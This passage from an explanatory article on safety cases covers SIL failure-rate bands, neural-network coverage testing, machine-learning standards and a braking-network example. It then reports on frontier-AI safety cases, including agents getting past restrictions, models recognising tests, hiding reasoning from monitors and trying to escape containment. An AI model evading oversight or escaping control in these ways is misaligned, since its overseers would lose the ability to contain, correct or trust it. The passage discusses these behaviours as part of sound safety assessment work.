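| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These figures follow from the 3/*n* rule, applied to the strictest failure rate in each band.

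The per-demand figures, by which the braking network's 3,000 passes seem to qualify it for SIL 2, are for equipment that has to act no more than once a year. A driver might have 50 braking episodes a year. If that driver spends 300 hours a year on the road, a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 episodes allows one violation every 6,000 hours. If every violation counts as dangerous, that rate is about 17 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get below that limit, the network would need about 50,000 passes. Carmakers have their own standards, but they must also choose between rates per episode and rates per hour.

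### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

The program that runs a trained network is short, because it repeats the same simple arithmetic in every layer. One image usually runs every line and takes every branch, so the braking network would reach full coverage on its first frame. An untrained network with random numbers would do the same. The stored numbers determine what the network does, and engineers can't trace any one of them to a requirement such as "report the distance within 2 metres".

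Testers could instead measure coverage of the network's units, by checking that each ReLU unit outputs zero in some tests and a positive number in others. But this can miss an error even in a tiny network. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ½ ReLU(*x* − 1)

for *x* above 0 and up to 2, and suppose *y* must never exceed 1.2. The first unit is always positive in this range, so two tests, at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 1.1, cover every combination of cases that can occur. The outputs are 0.5 and 1.05, so both tests pass. But at *x* = 2 the output is 1.5.

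Although high coverage of the units doesn't show that the outputs are correct, low coverage is a useful warning, because a unit that no test activates may respond to something missing from the tests.

### Rules written for learned components

In 2024 EASA published a concept paper with non-binding guidance on machine learning. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a component will operate and to show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. It also asks them to test the trained model on data kept separate from its training data, and to estimate how well its performance will carry over to new inputs. The acceptable failure rate for each component depends on the harm a failure could do.

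In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint working group to write an aviation standard for machine learning (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). Like DO-178C, it is meant to be a process standard, so following it would not by itself establish a violation rate.

For cars, Salako and Muhammad describe four standards that cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Under it, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it, and the rating sets how rigorous the development must be. But a braking network that overestimates the distance to a mirrored tanker ahead has not malfunctioned, because it is computing what its training produced. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, in which a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation.

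ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components and gives guidance on building a convincing argument that those components are safe. It treats the data as needing its own safety requirements and checks. The fourth standard, UL 4600, gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous system's safety claims.

None of the four sets a violation rate for a camera network. ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to choose an acceptance criterion and decide how much testing would show that it is met. UL 4600 requires an argument for safety but sets no pass mark. A manufacturer could therefore offer the 3,000 episodes as evidence under either standard, but would have to justify both the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the claim that the tests resemble actual use.

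Test data can also be "representative" in two senses. They may include every condition found in use, or they may match the proportions in which those conditions occur. With 1,500 rainy and 1,500 dry episodes, the braking tests would be representative of the weather in the first sense but probably not the second. The 0.1 per cent bound requires data that are representative in the second sense, or a correction based on the known proportions. An assessor should therefore ask an applicant which sense the evidence supports.

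### How a safety case uses test results

Bloomfield and colleagues observe that regulators of new technology increasingly state what a developer must achieve but not how to show it. The developer then has to argue that it has met the requirement, usually in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, so one for daylight driving would not cover driving at night.

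Bloomfield and colleagues' templates use a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with more precise claims and divides those until evidence can support or refute each one directly. The developer must justify each step with a side claim, for example that the smaller claims together imply the larger one.

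Their template for a sensor that uses machine learning bases confidence on real and simulated trials and on how the developers built and checked the component. The template contains no results, but it can be filled in for the braking network. The top claim might be "the network is accurate enough for emergency braking in daylight on dry roads". The table shows what would support its main parts.

| Claim | Support |
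|---|---|
| The testers recorded no violation in 3,000 episodes | The test record |
| The rangefinder would have revealed a violation | Trials with known violations, and a judgement that real ones are similar |
| The episodes match those on the road | Counts of weather, roads and traffic, and a judgement that no important condition is missing |
| The network in the car is the one that passed | Records of every version |
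| The car doesn't hit the one ahead if every report is within 2 metres and the brakes and road are as assumed | Proof |
| A rate of at most 1 violation in 1,000 episodes is low enough | Judgement of the harm it could cause |

The statistical calculation uses the first four rows. Tests directly support only the first row, and the second and third depend partly on judgement. ScenicProver, the tool described earlier, can generate a case like this automatically, but a person still has to judge whether the case's assumptions are true.

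Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a large overestimate in a later test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false, such as finding that all the rainy episodes took place in light drizzle. They also suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

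They admit that how to combine such doubts with a statistical confidence level is still a research question. Often, the assessor judges that the developer has dealt with each doubt well enough to ignore it. The final confidence then equals the statistical confidence, or is described only as "adequate". For the braking network, confidence would stay at 95 per cent. If the assessor instead saw a 10 per cent chance that the episodes were unrepresentative, a cautious calculation would add this to the 5 per cent chance of a wrong bound, leaving 85 per cent confidence.

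### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. They thought such cases could help both self-regulating companies and governments, but that more had to happen before the cases could substantially inform decisions.

OpenAI took up safety cases after several incidents in which its AI agents got past their restrictions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as a "north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each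 new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's proposal has three technical parts: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. It applies to reinforcement learning but not to the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition stops further progress. It also recommends repeatedly using versions of the models in training to attack the containment systems.

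Another member of the team then writes a dissent, according to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected training.

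By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet fully trust the models' own behaviour. The safety case at that stage therefore depends more on the premise that the model cannot escape than on the premise that it would not try. OpenAI tests the first premise by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If they fail, that is evidence about those models, but a later model may be better at escaping.

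OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims, listed by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so while OpenAI's employees were using them.
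- Developers could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

How much the second and third claims are worth will depend largely on Apollo's result on the fourth. Missed attempts weaken any upper limit on how often models try, just as missed violations weakened the limit for the braking network. If models can hide their reasoning completely, finding no attempts in their visible reasoning puts no limit on how often they try.

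### When a safety case makes weak evidence look strong

A safety case can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Its writer is usually trying to show that a system is safe, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Once the safety case cites a document for the claim "the episodes match those on the road", a busy reviewer may treat the claim as settled, even if the document covers only weather conditions.

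In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently received a safety case. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record, much like a long run of passed tests, had discouraged them from looking for the hazard.

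A developer could make a similar mistake by claiming that an AI model stays within its authorised limits because it never exceeded them in testing. GPT-6 Astra had this result, but it may have recognised the tests.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, presumably because a list can't cover a risk that nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would keep more of the evidence, because a developer who counts only successful escapes would record no failures if a sandbox blocked 20 escape attempts.

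Defenders of safety cases can reply that a developer who releases a model without one relies on the same doubtful premises without writing them down. An assessor can at least see from the braking table which claims to challenge. OpenAI's dissents and vetoes also address the writer's bias directly, by making someone responsible for finding the weak points and giving others the power to stop the run.

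This is a good reply to the charge that safety cases hide doubts, provided the dissenter has enough time, access and independence. It doesn't make up for missing evidence. A dissenter improves the safety case by pointing out that the braking tests included no fog, but the manufacturer still has to test the network in fog or keep the system from relying on it there.

Outside assessors can be more independent than a colleague, but thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements give them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo plans to publish two reports covering its findings and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
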